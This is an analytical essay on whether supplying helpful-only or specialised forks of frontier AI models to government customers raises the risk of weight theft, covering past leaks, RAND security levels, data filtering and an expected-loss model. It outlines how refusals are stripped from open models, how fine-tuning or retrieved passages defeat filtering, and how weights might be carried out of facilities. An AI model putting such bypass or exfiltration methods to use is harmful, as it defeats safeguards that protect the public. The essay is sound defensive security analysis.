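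RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy appeared on a public forum about a week later. In 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people outside the developer who had received a copy of the model, as a defense customer would if it ran the model on its own installation.

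### What a fork saves the thief

Someone who steals a helpful-only fork doesn't have to remove any refusals, which saves some time, but perhaps not much. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes Heretic, a free program that strips refusals from open models. The user types two lines of instructions, and the program can finish in a few minutes. A very large model would take longer and need far more hardware, but the thief would need much of that hardware to run the model anyway.

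A thief who steals the fork also needs somewhat less skill and faces less uncertainty than one who has to remove the refusals. Removing them can make a model less accurate, as the EdgeRunner tests showed, and the thief might not notice which answers had become wrong. The vendor would presumably have tested its own fork for this. But anyone able to steal a leading company's weights probably has, or can hire, people who can remove the refusals and test the result.

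How much work a fork saves a thief also depends on where the company put its restrictions. A thief who stole the weights of Anthropic's Fable would also have Mythos and would not need a fork. A thief who stole one of OpenAI's ordinary models, such as GPT-6 Astra, would still have to remove its trained refusals. OpenAI's fork, GPT-6 Cyber, is the more attractive target because it also has extra cyber training, which removing Astra's refusals would not reproduce.

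A fork can also make theft easier by adding copies. RAND warns that thieves can get the weights from "additional (less secure) copies" even when the rest of the system is well protected. A fork can also give more people access to the weights, including the staff who train it, the cloud operator's engineers and the agency's administrators. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted on limiting access to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

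Much of this extra exposure comes from local hosting. An agency that installs even the standard model on its own air-gapped network creates another copy and gives more people access to it.

### Knowledge missing from the standard model

A fork is much more valuable to a thief if it contains knowledge that the standard model lacks. It might have been trained on classified data, or on documents about a dangerous subject that the developer filtered out of the standard model's pretraining data. Such filtering is meant to keep the knowledge out of the standard model's weights, whereas refusal training leaves it there.

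O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main collection. The strictest filter discarded everything flagged. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless biology in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

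The researchers tested the models on questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version that didn't show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

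O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as a thief would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so they don't claim that 10,000 steps is much in absolute terms. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The public dataset they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, which could stop a small group but not a government.

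A simpler weakness of filtering is that the filtered models used the answer well when the researchers put a passage containing it into the prompt. Fine-tuning combined with such passages defeated every defense in the study. The models were small, were not trained as chatbots and answered only test questions, so the results may not apply fully to a leading commercial model.

Later results are mixed, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Other teams have also used filtering to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one test found it ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a general tendency like toxicity. Nobody has shown that it can remove offensive hacking knowledge while keeping defensive knowledge, and a military cyber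 unit would want both anyway.

If filtering works for biology, a company could have a good reason to keep an unfiltered fork for a government biodefense laboratory. That fork would be a better target than the public model, because a thief couldn't recreate it just by removing the public model's refusals.

As an alternative, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping one filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Stolen weights would then lack that knowledge. A thief might target the database instead and find it easier to steal, since it could be much smaller than the model. But the laboratory could limit who opens which files, as it does with other sensitive documents.

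### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts helped estimate how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, called OC1 to OC5. RAND then matched each category with a security level and listed the defenses that level would require. Each level includes the defenses of the levels below it.

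| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Strong sign-in, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
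| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters most for insider threats. SL2 does not cover them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A laboratory can therefore fully meet SL2 and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee.

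In 2024 RAND thought SL5, the highest security level, was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### What level have AI companies reached?

There is little public evidence of how well laboratories protect their weights. In *Security*, a talk in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She co-leads a task force that works with the laboratories on security, so she was in a good position to judge, but she stressed that the estimate was her own and that the companies don't publish this information. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and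 laptops.

That estimate is more than a year old, but newer documents don't suggest that anyone has reached the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the task force, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. No laboratory appears to have published an independent audit confirming its current level.

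Anthropic has been fairly open about which insiders its rules cover. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard then in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company working under a state's influence.

The third version of the policy, from 2026, seems stricter, but SL4 looks more like a goal for the industry than a promise Anthropic is making on its own. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reads the policy as now requiring Anthropic's security to protect against insiders. It also reports that Anthropic names SL4 and recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments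 make sense only if its competitors match them, and gives a RAND security level as an example.

Anthropic publishes risk reports with a section on weight security. The personal blog rud.is (2026) describes cyber risks as the biggest influence on changes to the August 2026 report, including that section. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. That is a different problem from stolen weights, but it is a reason to want outside checks on a company's beliefs about its own security.

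Better hardware could make the weights harder to steal. In confidential computing, a chip keeps the weights encrypted except while working on them, so even the machine's administrator can't easily copy them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that industry and government experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Both still need work. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, but neither measure is among the recommendations they identify as matching its business.

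### Would a classified site guard the weights better?

A classified site may already have much of the security that the laboratories are trying to build. The SL5 draft borrows heavily from the rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. It calls for an air-gapped network, shielded equipment and two people present for the most sensitive access. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff vetting as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and they aren't sure it is enough.

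But if the company trains a fork in its own data center and then delivers it to a classified site, thieves can attack either site, and good security at the agency doesn't protect the company's copy. A fork made entirely inside the classified facility avoids this problem because the company has no copy of it.

Classified networks can also be breached. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies in its examples of severe breaches, and it cites press reports on hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency and the CIA. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, took the CIA tools from an isolated network in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The network's isolation did not stop him because he already had access to it. In 2024 he was sentenced to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

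Weights are harder to smuggle out than most files because they are so large. If a facility physically limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte model over the network would take about 23 days, and someone should notice before then. But a drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket, so the limit only helps if guards also control what people carry out.

Physical access is a particular problem for edge devices, which an enemy could capture. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial protections for AI chips generally don't account for physical attacks. Account checks and the facility's guards wouldn't protect the weights once an enemy had the device.

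### A calculation of expected loss

The effect of an extra copy depends on how likely someone is to steal it and how much harm the theft would add:

expected loss = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is the chance that someone steals a particular copy in a given year, and h is the additional harm if they do. The table uses invented numbers to compare adding a fork with adding another copy of the standard model. For its first three rows, assume that:

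- With a stolen standard model, a thief can do 100 units of harm after removing the refusals.
- With a helpful-only fork that has the same knowledge, the thief can do 105 units, because it saves some work.
- The company's own copy of the standard model has a 2% chance of theft each year, for an expected loss of 2.00 units.
- If a thief takes both models in one break-in, the fork adds only 5 units.

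In the last row, the company has filtered the standard model, which reduces its value to a thief to 40 units. The fork has the knowledge the standard model lacks, plus classified data, and is worth 200 units.

| Where the extra copy is | Chance of theft per year | Total loss if it is the standard model | Total loss if it is a fork | Increase from choosing the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own data center | 2%, in the same break-in | 2.00 | 2.10 | 5% |
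| One classified site | 0.5% | 2.50 | 2.53 | 1% |
| Five lightly guarded sites | 3% each | 17.00 | 17.75 | 4% |
| One classified site, fork with extra knowledge | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 80% |

Choosing a fork makes little difference in the first three rows, where its only advantage to a thief is that it doesn't refuse requests. The number of copies and how well the sites protect them matter much more. Even with the standard model, using five lightly guarded sites raises the expected loss from 2 units to 17. In the last row, the fork nearly doubles the loss despite good security, because it contains knowledge the thief couldn't get from the standard model.

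The comparison assumes that the customer would install the standard model at the same sites. If the customer would otherwise have used the vendor's cloud, and wants local copies only because a fork is available, then the decision to supply the fork causes all the extra loss. With five lightly guarded sites, that extra loss would be 15.75 units instead of 0.75.

The result also depends on the thief's skill and the fork's training. If the thief were so bad at removing refusals that the standard model was worth only 50 units to them, choosing a fork for the classified site would raise the total by 22%, from 1.25 to about 1.53. Tools such as Heretic make that case less likely. A fork with additional attack training, like GPT-6 Cyber, might be worth 150 units to a thief. Choosing it for the same site would raise the total by 10%, from 2.50 to 2.75.

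Adding up the chance of theft at each site slightly overstates the danger from many copies, because a second theft of the same model adds little. With five independent sites at 3% each, the chance of at least one theft is 14.1%, not 15%. More seriously, nobody outside these organizations knows the real chances, and they may be rising. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. A stolen cyber fork could even help the thief steal the next model.

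### How a stolen fork loses value

Anyone can already download a model that refuses almost nothing. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 open models with their refusals edited out, up from about 600 in 2024. Such models are also sold commercially. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a California startup that sells a version of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 for work such as offensive hacking. Abliteration launched its version a month after the original came out. The company says the model still won't write text depicting child sexual abuse or promoting self-harm.

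Abliteration claims that the edit leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, but EdgeRunner's results are a reason to doubt this. Still, even a slightly damaged model makes stealing weights less worthwhile if it is free or cheap.

A thief who stole an unrestricted variant would therefore gain mainly its lead over the best open models. Casper and colleagues put that lead at 6 to 12 months, based on analyses from 2024 and 2025. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, puts it at less than a year, according to NPR. Both estimates are of general capability, and the lead in cyber skills could be larger or smaller.

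Suppose open models steadily close the fork's lead over nine months. A thief who steals the fork on the day of release gets the full benefit. One who steals it six months later starts with a third of the original lead and has a third of the time left, which gives about one-ninth of the total benefit. That share rises to a quarter if open models take 12 months to catch up, and falls to zero if they take six. Forks also tend to come out later than the models they are based on, so part of the lead may be gone before the customer receives its copy.

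This decline protects much less against a thief who stays in the network. RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a spy could take each new version as it arrives. A thief who gets in only once could try to improve the stolen model, but would then need the company's training methods. These may be easier to steal than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

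Classified information in a fork keeps its value even when open models improve. A better open model still wouldn't contain the names of an agency's informants, so a stolen fork that did would stay dangerous for as long as those people were at risk.
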